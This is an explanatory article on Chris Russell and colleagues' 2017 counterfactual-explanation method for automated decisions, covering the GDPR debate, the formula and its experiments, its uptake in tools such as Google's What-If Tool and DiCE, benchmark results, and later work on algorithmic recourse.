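# Chris Russell's counterfactual explanations and their uptake in software, research and law

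## The 2017 proposal and how it finds a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have to differ for a model to give a different result. In the usual example, a lender's model turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns that their income was £15,000 too low, but learns nothing about how the model works.

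Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, used this example to argue that organisations should give counterfactual explanations of automated decisions to anyone who asks, and gave a formula for finding them. The "black box" of the title is a model whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow, so an outsider can examine only its inputs and outputs. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* accepted the paper in December 2017 and published it in May 2018, the month the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect.

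The authors came from different fields. Sandra Wachter, the lead author, works on technology law and AI regulation and now holds professorships in Potsdam and at Oxford, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Two new professors for the HPI*. Brent Mittelstadt is a data ethicist and, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, Professor of Data Ethics and Policy. Chris Russell came from computer vision, the part of machine learning that deals with images, and in 2017 worked at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Surrey. In September 2023 he became Dieter Schwarz Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, a post he still holds according to Exeter College's *Dr Chris Russell*.

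The paper does not state who did which part. Russell probably contributed most to the formula and the experiments, since he was the only machine-learning researcher of the three. A fairness paper he published the same year with other co-authors also uses the same law-school data as this paper's main experiment. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy*, the joint work was cited in guidelines to the GDPR and included in Google's What-If Tool.

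### The dispute over a right to explanation

The proposal grew out of a dispute about what the GDPR requires. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for instance where the person consents. The organisation that decides how the data are used (the "controller") must then at least let the person concerned (the "data subject") obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also require the controller to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble.

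Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. Newspapers and official reports repeated this claim. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who later co-wrote the counterfactual proposal, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi disputed it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from an account of why it reached a particular decision. On their reading, Articles 13 to 15 require only the general account, which they called a "right to be informed". They also pointed out that an earlier draft included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, which the final text omitted, apparently on purpose.

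Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought this was an overreaction. They argued that information about the logic has to be meaningful to the data subject, who is presumably not a technical expert, and that a duty to provide it is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The EU's Court of Justice addressed these provisions in a 2025 judgment.

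In the counterfactual paper, Wachter and colleagues still held that no binding right to an explanation existed, and added that even a binding one would cover few decisions, since most have some human involvement or lesser effects. They also noted that complex models are hard to explain to anybody, and that companies want to protect trade secrets and stop people gaming the system. To avoid these obstacles without trying to settle the legal question, they proposed that controllers should voluntarily offer counterfactual explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human was involved.

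What would the explanations be for? The authors started from the data subject and proposed three aims.

- **To understand** why the model gave this result. The statement about income shows the applicant one fact on which the refusal depended.
- **To contest** the decision. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a controller need not reveal which data mattered, and a person might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual that names income points to the record worth checking.
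- **To alter** future decisions. The applicant knows what to aim for, provided that the lender still uses the same model when they come back. The authors suggested that a controller could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual that the person meets within a set period.

Selbst and Powles wanted to apply a similar standard, judging information by whether it enables the data subject to do something, such as contest a decision. The two sides' views on the purpose of an explanation were closer than their dispute over the word "right" suggests.

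### The search

Training a model usually means adjusting its internal weights until its predictions fit the known answers. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Write $x$ for the person's actual features (a feature is one input that the model uses, such as income or age), $f$ for the trained model and $y'$ for the result the person wants. The search looks for an altered set of features $x'$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

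$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the model's output for the altered features is from the target, and the distance function $d$ measures how far those features are from the real ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. When $\lambda$ is small, the distance matters more, so $x'$ stays close to $x$. The procedure therefore solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$.

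Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell searched for counterfactuals with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, and reported that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to do equally well. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations for the same person.

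(The phrase "without opening the black box" needs some care here. Adam works from gradients, that is, from how the output changes as each input shifts slightly, and computing these for a neural network normally takes access to the network itself. The box stays shut for the person who receives the explanation. Whoever computes it usually has to look inside.)

Much depends on $d$. The authors recommended, as a sensible first choice, adding up the absolute change in each feature after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

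$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median across the dataset. Dividing by it puts pounds, years and exam marks on a common scale, and penalises a given change less in a feature that varies widely among people. A few extreme values affect it less than they affect the standard deviation.

Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Each further unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to the total, so if one feature moves the prediction most for a given amount, nothing is gained by spreading the change over others. With squared changes, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing to the total and later steps add more and more, so the solution with the smallest total changes every feature a little.

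In an invented example, a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 25, in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10 and is refused. Either raising income to 45 or cutting debt to 2.5 would alone bring the score to 25, which leaves open which change to give as the explanation.

| | Change needed | Distance if debt has a MAD of 3 | Distance if debt has a MAD of 6 |
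|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income from 30 to 45 (MAD 10) | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cut debt from 10 to 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The counterfactual changes income when the median absolute deviation (MAD) of debt is 3, and changes debt when it is 6. The difference comes only from how widely debts vary among the other people in the data, since the applicant and the lender's rule are the same in both cases.

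In the same example, with the debt MAD at 3, increasing $\lambda$ brings the score closer to the target of 25. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the best solution raises income only to 40, for a score of 20. At 0.1 income reaches 44.5, and at 1 it reaches 44.95. Debt stays at 10 throughout. The score never quite reaches the target, so anyone using the method has to decide what counts as close enough, and a strict lender would still refuse an applicant with an income of 44.95. If we had squared the scaled changes instead, the smallest change that reaches 25 would have been to raise income by about 11 and cut debt by about 2, even though raising income alone would be enough.

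### Five law students

The paper's main test uses data on American law students. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They chose these data partly because models trained on them are known to show bias against Black students. For each of five students, they then asked what would have to change for the network to predict a score of 0, the average on their scale. Two of the five were already above average, so their counterfactuals describe changes that would lower their predicted scores.

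The dataset records race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. The original search did not restrict race to these values, so it gave students of both races meaningless ones such as 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell fixed this by running the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the result closer to the student's real data. The table shows the corrected results for three distance functions.

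| Student | Predicted score | Actual GPA, LSAT | Squared changes, unscaled | Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute changes, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, Black | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
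| 4, Black | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The unscaled distance produces impossible GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4 because it treats one grade point as equal to one exam mark, although a grade point covers a far larger part of its range. Scaling by the standard deviation brings the GPAs back to plausible values but still changes all of them slightly. Using absolute changes scaled by the MAD leaves every GPA unchanged. The explanation for student 1 is then that an LSAT score of 34.0 would have given an average prediction. Student 3 would have needed to score 33.5 and be white.

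Race changed only for the two Black students, and it changed for them under all three distance functions. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. Changing race adds to the distance, so the closest counterfactual would keep race the same if changing it had no effect on the prediction.

A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race. It may only mean that a smaller change to something else was enough, or that changing race would have pushed the prediction the wrong way. Student 5's counterfactual mentions only the exam, even though the score came from the same race-dependent network. A lender or a law school therefore could not show that its model is unbiased by pointing to counterfactuals that leave race out. The authors said this explicitly, and thought large-scale statistical analysis was a better tool for finding systematic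 bias. They also noted that dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

The second test used a similar network that predicts the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features. The goal was to find changes that would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5. Each of the three published counterfactuals changes one or two features. For example, a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given one woman a score of 0.51.

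These demonstrations use small networks and cover eight people in all. They show that the search runs and that its output fits in a sentence. The authors argued that a refused applicant could understand that sentence and act on it, but they did not test this with anyone.

### What the authors conceded

The formula treats features as independent, as if income could rise while everything else stayed the same. In practice, a higher income may come with a new career, which changes other features too, so the advice may not work. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this but defended the assumption. They wrote that independence is a reasonable assumption when the purpose is to spot errors in the data, and that an accurate causal model (a description of which features influence which others, and by how much) is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. The first argument is sound for contesting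 a decision. It is much weaker for changing one, because the applicant needs to know what else will change along with income. Later researchers pressed the causal objection hard.

There is also no single right counterfactual. The closest one might involve changing something the person cannot change, while a slightly more distant one involves something they can. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed offering several, but left the number and the choice of distance function to future work. They also did not yet recommend the method for images. A search can flip a model's label for a photograph through barely visible changes, and the altered picture then seems to lie just outside the range of real images. An explanation based on it would describe an impossible world. They called counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation, insufficient where people need to know how a whole system functions.

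### Precursors

Most parts of the proposal already existed. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis had analysed statements about what would have happened in terms of the possible worlds closest to the actual one, and $d$ expresses that closeness as a number. David Martens and Foster Provost had explained software's classifications of documents by finding words whose removal would change the result, for example so that a web page no longer counted as "adult". According to Wachter and colleagues, this was the only earlier machine-learning work that shared their interest in changing an outcome, but it could not easily handle added words or quantities such as income. In legal scholarship, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had proposed in 2014 letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect.

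The most similar existing technique was the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a model misclassify it. DeepFool, a well-known method, looks for the smallest such change. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name" and said its optimisation techniques could also be used to find counterfactual explanations. But researchers in that field wanted to fool models, and most of their methods made tiny changes to many pixels. Changes of that kind are useless as an explanation for a loan applicant.

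Most explanation research had taken a different approach. Methods such as LIME (2016) fit a simple model around one decision and use it to estimate how much each feature counts, which is now called feature attribution. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy curve for a model with a single feature and asked how to bring its score down to −10. A straight line fitted tightly around the starting point suggested a feature value of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual gave 2.15, which works. They chose the curve to make this point, and they granted that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

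They could fairly call the combination new. They took an optimisation others used for attacks, gave it a distance function that favours short answers, applied it to ordinary records about people, and tied the result to what a data subject might want to do under the GDPR. The mathematics is simple, and anyone who could already train a neural network could run the search with the same tools.

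## Spread through software, textbooks and benchmarks

In September 2018, four months after the journal published the 2017 paper, Google brought counterfactuals to people who build models with the What-If Tool, a visual interface for examining a trained model without writing code. It came as part of TensorBoard, the dashboard for Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow. The user selects one case from a dataset, such as a loan applicant, and the tool finds the most similar other case for which the model predicts a different result, rather than running the search described in the 2017 paper.

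Wexler (2018) announced the launch in *The What-If Tool* and called these cases "counterfactuals", without naming any of the proposal's three authors. In a research paper with the same short title, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) attributed the term "counterfactual examples" to Wachter and warned that the causal literature uses "counterfactual" differently. Google had adopted the idea and the term but developed its own method.

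### The nearest real case

To compare two cases $a$ and $b$, the tool adds up their differences over all features:

$$d(a, b) = \sum_{\text{numbers}} \frac{|a_k - b_k|}{\mathrm{SD}_k} \;+ \sum_{\text{categories that differ}} m_k$$

For a numerical feature such as age, it divides the difference by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature such as occupation, a match adds nothing and a mismatch adds $m_k$, the probability that two cases picked at random share the same value. If 90% of people have one value and 10% have another, a mismatch adds 0.82. If there are ten equally common values, a mismatch adds 0.1.

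Adding absolute differences in this way is called the L1 norm, and Wexler and colleagues made it the default because they thought non-experts would find it more intuitive. Users can switch to the L2 norm, which uses squared differences. They can also supply their own distance function when they run the tool in a notebook, according to *Find a Counterfactual*, a guide from PAIR, the Google group behind the tool.

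The rule for numbers is close to the 2017 one but uses the standard deviation instead of the median absolute deviation (MAD). The change might matter for the census data that Google used in its demonstration. About 90% of the people in the data have capital gains of zero, so the MAD of that feature is zero and the 2017 formula would divide by zero. The standard deviation avoids this problem, but a few gains of up to $100,000 inflate it, so a difference of a few thousand dollars counts for less.

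The tool returns a combination of features that somebody actually had, so it cannot suggest an impossible grade-point average such as −1.6. It also needs only the model's outputs, whereas the 2017 search usually needs more information about the model.

What gets lost is the smallest change. The invented lender of the previous section would have approved its applicant at an income of 45 with the debt left at 10. If the nearest approved applicant on file earns 52 and owes 8, the tool shows 52 and 8. That person may also differ in features that the model ignores, and the tool does not separate those from the ones that mattered. (A lender could hardly show one customer's record to another, either. The method suits people who already have the data in front of them.)

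### Capital gains of zero

An example from Wexler and colleagues shows how a single counterfactual can mislead. They trained a neural network on the census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and picked someone with capital gains of $3,411 whom the network placed below that line. The nearest counterfactual, a slightly younger person who works longer hours, has capital gains of $0. Yet when they edited the first person's capital gains to $20,000, the score for the higher bracket rose from 0.336 to 0.991.

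Raising capital gains increases the network's score, and so apparently does reducing them to zero, because the score does not rise steadily with this feature. Wexler and colleagues plotted the score while varying only capital gains, and found that the network treats small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income. Zero is weak evidence either way, since most people at every income level report it. A gain of $3,411 falls in the dip between zero and large gains, so a move in either direction raises the score.

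Someone who saw only the nearest counterfactual might conclude that capital gains count against people, while the edit alone might suggest that every extra dollar helps. The counterfactual also differs from the original person in age and working hours, so it doesn't show how much of the changed prediction, if any, comes from capital gains. Finding their effect required a plot of the whole range. The 2017 search could mislead in the same way, since $3,411 is much closer to zero than to $20,000.

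### Who used the tool, and whether it still works

Wexler and colleagues first intended their tool for data journalists, activists and civil society groups. But it requires a trained model and a dataset, and its users turned out to be computer-science students, data scientists, product managers and engineers. None of the uses Wexler and colleagues describe involves explaining a decision to the person it affected.

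Only one of their three case studies relies on the counterfactual search. Students at MIT trained a model to imitate the Boston police's decisions to search or frisk people, using a dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015. For many encounters, the nearest case with the opposite prediction was identical apart from the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students had not planned to look at officers much, but they concluded that the officer affected the model's predictions more than age, gender or race did. This is a good use of a nearest neighbour, because the comparison is hard to misread when two real cases differ in one feature. However, the students were auditing a model, whereas the 2017 paper was meant to help refused applicants.

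Google appears to have stopped maintaining the What-If Tool. TensorBoard's *Releases* described it as unsupported in version 2.12.3, which redirects users to Google's newer Learning Interpretability Tool. That version came before TensorFlow 2.13, which was announced in July 2023 (TensorFlow, 2023). The notebook version still installs, and PyPI's *witwidget* listed 1.8.1 as the current release in November 2026, but DepScope's *witwidget* dates that release to October 2021. The source code changed as late as September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* in turn recommends the What-If Tool to people who want to explore general-purpose models.

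### What other toolkits compute

Microsoft's DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, stays closer to the 2017 formula. *CARLA*, a 2021 comparison of such methods by Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, describes it as a gradient search that balances closeness to the original person against diversity among the explanations. DiCE therefore provides a way to choose the several explanations that the 2017 paper proposed offering.

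Microsoft's *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML* identifies the method behind the diversity term as a determinantal point process, which scores a set of answers by the determinant of a table of their pairwise similarities. For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. Two identical answers score 0, two with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75, and two with nothing in common score 1. A search that rewards this score will avoid offering an applicant incomes of 45 and 45.1 as alternatives. DiCE also lets users fix features or limit their range. It is still in development, as piwheels' *dice-ml* lists a release from July 2025.

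Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon, offers several counterfactual methods, one of which it accurately describes as an extension of the 2017 search. IBM's AI Explainability 360 instead uses the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which IBM's researchers published in 2018. CEM also searches for a small change that alters the prediction, but it penalises a mixture of absolute and squared changes.

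The R package "counterfactuals" is the clearest example of software that cites the 2017 paper without using its method. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, open with the paper's loan example and credit the paper for it. But the package implements three other methods, which Dandl and Hofheinz (2026) list in the version 1.0.0 manual, *Counterfactual Explanations*.

- **WhatIf** is the What-If Tool's nearest-case method, extended so that it can return several cases.
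- **NICE** also begins with the nearest real case that has a different prediction. It then copies that case's values into the original one at a time, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. This removes many of the irrelevant differences that the What-If Tool leaves in.
- **MOC** uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate answers. It pursues four aims at once: a prediction in the desired range, closeness to the original, few changed features and similarity to real data. It returns a set of answers, each of which could improve on one aim only by doing worse on another.

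The 2017 formula addresses the first two of MOC's aims directly and the third through its choice of distance, but it has no term for similarity to real data. Dandl and colleagues also argue that several counterfactuals are more useful than one, partly because a set is more likely to include one that suits the person. The census example supports their case for offering several.

### The 2017 search in a benchmark

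CARLA is a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, built by Pawelczyk and colleagues. They credit the 2017 paper with popularising counterfactual explanations and include its search method among the 11 they tested. They used the methods to explain a neural network and a simpler logistic regression on census, credit and criminal-justice data.

The table gives their results for the neural network on the census data. It covers the five methods that, like the 2017 search, treat features as independent. AR-LIME adapts a method for algorithmic recourse, and Growing Spheres samples random points at increasing distances from the original until the model classifies one differently.

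| Method | Unnecessary changes per case | Changes to age, sex or race per case | Success rate | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.00 | 0.14 | 28% | 1.59 |
| CEM | 3.96 | 0.66 | 100% | 1.10 |
| DiCE | 0.53 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.77 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2017 search | 4.45 | 0.83 | 50% | 15.72 |

This was the 2017 search's worst result. It succeeded every time on the credit data, and on the census data with logistic regression, in 0.03 seconds or less. No method won overall. Pawelczyk and colleagues named CEM the leader for smallest total changes, AR-LIME and DiCE for fewest features changed, and Growing Spheres for speed, but they did not name the 2017 search a leader on any measure.

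Among the five methods, the 2017 search changed age, sex and race most often, with both models and on both the census and the credit data. On the credit data, age was the only feature the methods were supposed to leave alone, and the search changed it for 71% of people with the neural network and 83% with logistic regression. But CARLA's version of the search has no setting for holding a feature fixed. Adding one would be easy, since Russell and his co-authors held race constant in their 2017 law-school test. The result is therefore a good reason to be careful when running the formula as it stands, but weak evidence against the approach.

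The unnecessary changes are a bigger problem for the original argument. Pawelczyk and colleagues put each changed feature back to its original value, one at a time, and counted how often the new prediction still held. With the neural network, the 2017 search made more than four unnecessary changes per case on the census data and more than six on the credit data. The 2017 paper had chosen to measure absolute changes because doing so should leave most features alone. The optimiser is probably the cause, because gradient steps shift every feature slightly and rarely return one to exactly its original value, even where the best solution leaves it unchanged. The law-school results appeared to one decimal place, which would hide changes that small.

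### Surveys and a textbook

A method that leads on nothing can still be the one that everybody tests against. Guidotti, in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, a survey with its own benchmark, observes that papers proposing a new method typically compare it with the 2017 search and with variants of the new method itself. The search suits this role because it is well known and takes only a few lines of code. (The What-If Tool's method, which is simpler still, has become a common baseline too, according to Dandl and colleagues.)

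In Guidotti's own tests, the best compromises came from methods that return real cases or build their answers from real feature values, though none was outstanding in any respect. Methods that construct new cases by optimisation, as the 2017 search does, were easy to adapt to a particular aim but often did not account for others and tended to be slow. No method achieved everything that researchers want from a counterfactual.

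Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook, explains two counterfactual methods in detail: the 2017 search, with its formula, and MOC, which Molnar helped to develop. Molnar criticises the 2017 search for ignoring whether a combination of features is realistic, and for how it handles categorical features. It dealt with race by running a separate search for each value, an approach that would take a million runs for six categorical features with ten values each.

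The loan example has probably been reused more widely than the mathematics. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), a review of counterfactuals in explainable AI and in causal research, says that both fields lack a clear and comprehensive definition of the term. It lists the 2017 paper among the works that introduce the idea through an example. The lack of a shared definition made it harder for researchers to test competing methods, but it made the paper convenient to cite, because an author could borrow the refused loan and then define a counterfactual to suit a new method. The paper's citation count therefore includes people who ran the search, people who tried to outperform it and people who needed an example for their introduction.

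### Claims of commercial use

The boldest claims about companies come from the universities of Oxford and Surrey. In their submissions to the UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research, both wrote that Google, IBM, Accenture, Vodafone and the drone insurer Flock had implemented counterfactual explanations in their products. Universities have a reason to make such claims strongly, because the assessment determines how much research funding they receive, and accounts of a project's effects outside academia made up a quarter of the overall score.

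Surrey makes its claim in a short note attached to its entry for Wachter and colleagues, and calls the paper "part of the what-if tool". The University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* is a full case study centred on Wachter's work. Both list the same companies, and both universities employed an author of the paper, so their agreement adds little evidence.

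Oxford wrote that Google acknowledges the What-If Tool to be "directly underpinned" by the research, citing two sources. In the first, a paper, Wexler and colleagues credit Wachter with a term. The second, PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, explains the nearest-case method and lists the 2017 paper under further reading. Both sources confirm that the tool drew on the research, but to a lesser extent than Oxford described. Oxford also presented the tool as a way for ordinary consumers to understand decisions, but its developers had found that it suited people with some experience of machine learning.

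The case study also claims that Google built counterfactual explanations into its cloud services and made them available to tens of thousands of businesses. AI Explanations, which Google Cloud launched in November 2019, mainly provided feature attribution. Counterfactuals were available through the What-If Tool, which Google documents as a way to inspect models hosted on its cloud platform. The tool gave business customers who opened it the nearest real case as a counterfactual.

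Oxford was more specific about Vodafone, naming the "Just 4U" payment plans of Vodafone South Africa and listing a senior Vodafone manager who could confirm the claim. This makes the Vodafone claim the most credible of the remaining four, though the case study does not describe what customers saw or how Vodafone computed it. Oxford listed no document or contact for IBM, Accenture or Flock. IBM does distribute counterfactual software in AI Explainability 360, but that software uses IBM's own method. The claims about Accenture and Flock may be true, but readers cannot check them from the case study.

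Oxford's summary also lists Google and Amazon among the companies that adopted Wachter's work on counterfactual explanations and bias tests. But in December 2020 Amazon adopted a fairness measure by the same three authors, not their counterfactual explanations.

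## From explanation to algorithmic recourse

An applicant who is refused a loan may learn that an income of £45,000 would have secured it, but still has to work out how to earn that much. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people "act rather than merely understand", but their formula finds an altered set of features without showing the applicant how to achieve it. From 2018, researchers began to study how to achieve such changes as a separate subject. They called it algorithmic recourse, meaning a person's ability to get a better decision from a model by changing things within their power.

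### Russell's repairs to the search

Russell's own follow-up, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), still focused on explanation. It kept the 2017 definition of a counterfactual but replaced the earlier search method, which had trouble with real credit data.

The data came from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. One feature, the number of months since the applicant's last missed payment, holds either an ordinary number or a code, such as −7 for someone with no missed payments. Going from 7 to 8 adds one month, but going from −7 to −8 replaces one code with another that has a different meaning. Statisticians usually split such a feature into one number and a yes/no indicator for each code. A search can then switch on two codes at once, a combination no real applicant could have. The 2017 remedy of running the search separately for each value would have taken about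 four million runs.

Russell used an integer program instead. This is a problem in which a solver minimises a sum under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. For each mixed feature $i$, the main constraint is

$$\sum_j d_{i,j} + d_{i,c} = 1, \qquad d_{i,j},\, d_{i,c} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $d_{i,j}$ is 1 if the feature takes code $j$, and $d_{i,c}$ is 1 if it takes an ordinary number. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, so every solution corresponds to a possible record. Approval is also a constraint, so every solution must meet the approval threshold. The 2017 search, by contrast, only approached its target as $\lambda$ grew, and became unstable when $\lambda$ was large.

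Russell's program also gives several answers. Wachter and colleagues had hoped to get alternatives by restarting their search from random points, but with a linear model every restart produces the same answer. Russell's program rules out the changes it has just used and solves again. It lifts any restriction that leaves no solution, and stops when an answer repeats.

The gain shows up in the law-school data. In 2017, race changed only in the Black students' counterfactuals. With several answers per student, the first white student would have fallen below average with an exam score of 33.9, with a GPA of 2.5, or by being Black. The dependence on race is now visible from a white student's explanation as well. (Russell used a logistic regression here rather than the 2017 neural network, so the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable.)

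The method handles only linear models, and its answers vary in usefulness. One FICO applicant failed only because an external risk estimate was missing and would have passed with an estimate of 72, so that person knows exactly what to do. Another would have passed if their accounts had been on file for an average of 352 months rather than 37. That answer is coherent, but acting on it would take 26 more years of credit history.

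### Actions and their cost

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, ruled out impossible advice from the start. They search for an action $a$, a list of changes to the person's features $x$:

$$\min_a \ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

The changed features must produce an approval from the model, and $a$ must belong to $A(x)$, the set of actions feasible for this person. For example, age cannot decrease, someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards can fall but must stay a whole number. An integer-programming solver either returns the minimum-cost action or proves that none exists. This took under 0.1 seconds in the reported tests.

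The proof matters as much as the advice because it lets an auditor count how many people the model leaves without recourse, at least within the limits the user set. The 2017 search can get stuck, so its failure to find a counterfactual doesn't show that none exists.

To measure difficulty, Ustun and colleagues took the largest shift in any feature's percentile:

$$\mathrm{cost}(a; x) = \max_j \left| Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j) \right|$$

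$Q_j$ gives the share of the population at or below a value. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for example from the median income to the 75th percentile.

They audited models on three credit datasets.

- **30,000 credit-card customers, 16 features.** They varied a setting that limits how many features the model uses. Accuracy barely moved, but at strict settings some people lost recourse altogether and the median cost for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The culprit was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggested asking about recent defaults instead.
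- **150,000 borrowers, 10 features.** They removed everyone under 35 from the training data. The median cost for young adults was 0.66, against 0.14 when the training data included them.
- **1,000 German loan applicants, 26 features.** They withheld gender from the model, and the cost of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk.

These costs only roughly measure effort, because by default a 25-percentile rise in income counts the same as a 25-percentile fall in debt. Feasible advice can also be bad. The suggestions for one 28-year-old include going from no payments 60 to 89 days overdue to one.

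The 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had named the goal of altering future decisions, but recourse as a mathematical problem developed alongside it and had its own precursors. Ustun and colleagues start from American credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and they place recourse beside inverse classification, a field with papers from 2010 about changing a model's inputs to get a desired output. They cite the 2017 paper mainly for its faults. They correctly say that its search is not limited to actionable changes, but they are wrong that it considers only changes seen in the training data, since it gave one law student a GPA of −1.6. Their description fits the What-If Tool better. Russell called their work concurrent, and his own paper appeared at the same conference as theirs in January 2019.

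Both integer programs need a linear model. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues removed that limit in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) with a method called MACE. It translates the model and the distance function into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance. If one does, MACE tries a shorter distance; if not, a longer one. Each check halves the remaining range, so ten checks determine the distance to the nearest counterfactual to within a thousandth of the starting range. When the solver finds no counterfactual, it proves that none exists within the distance checked. The method works for decision trees, random forests and neural networks, and users can hold features fixed.

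### Salary and savings

By this point, a method could find the nearest counterfactual that altered only features a person can change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that this counterfactual could still be poor advice, because changing one feature changes others.

In one example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000 by that formula. If salary and savings were independent, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 to be approved.

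Suppose that people in this position save 30% of their salary. The lender counts savings five times, so each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total, $1 from the salary itself and $1.50 from the 30 cents saved. The applicant is $25,000 short and therefore needs a raise of only $10,000.

Karimi and colleagues calculate this in three steps. They first work out what is particular to this person. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, the other $2,500 of the savings came from elsewhere. They then set the salary to $85,000. Finally, they recalculate everything that depends on salary, so savings become $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

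| Advice | Salary | Savings the advice assumes | Savings the applicant would have | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise salary, features independent | $100,000 | $25,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 |
| Raise savings, features independent | $75,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise salary, causal model | $85,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

An applicant who waited to reach $100,000 would overshoot by $37,500. Karimi and colleagues' method avoids this by looking for the action that takes the least effort, after accounting for its side effects, rather than the nearest set of features.

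The naive advice works here, although it wastes effort, but in other cases it can fail outright. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that a rice paddy on higher ground would have had a better predicted yield. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C per 100 metres, so the prediction may not improve at all after the move. Karimi and colleagues proved that advice taken straight from a counterfactual is certain to work only if the features it changes don't influence any others.

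Their framework also separates features that a person can change directly from features that can change only in other ways. People cannot set their own credit score, for example, but it changes when their salary or savings do. A method that treats the score as fixed ignores this effect, and one that treats it as actionable recommends changing it directly, which nobody can do.

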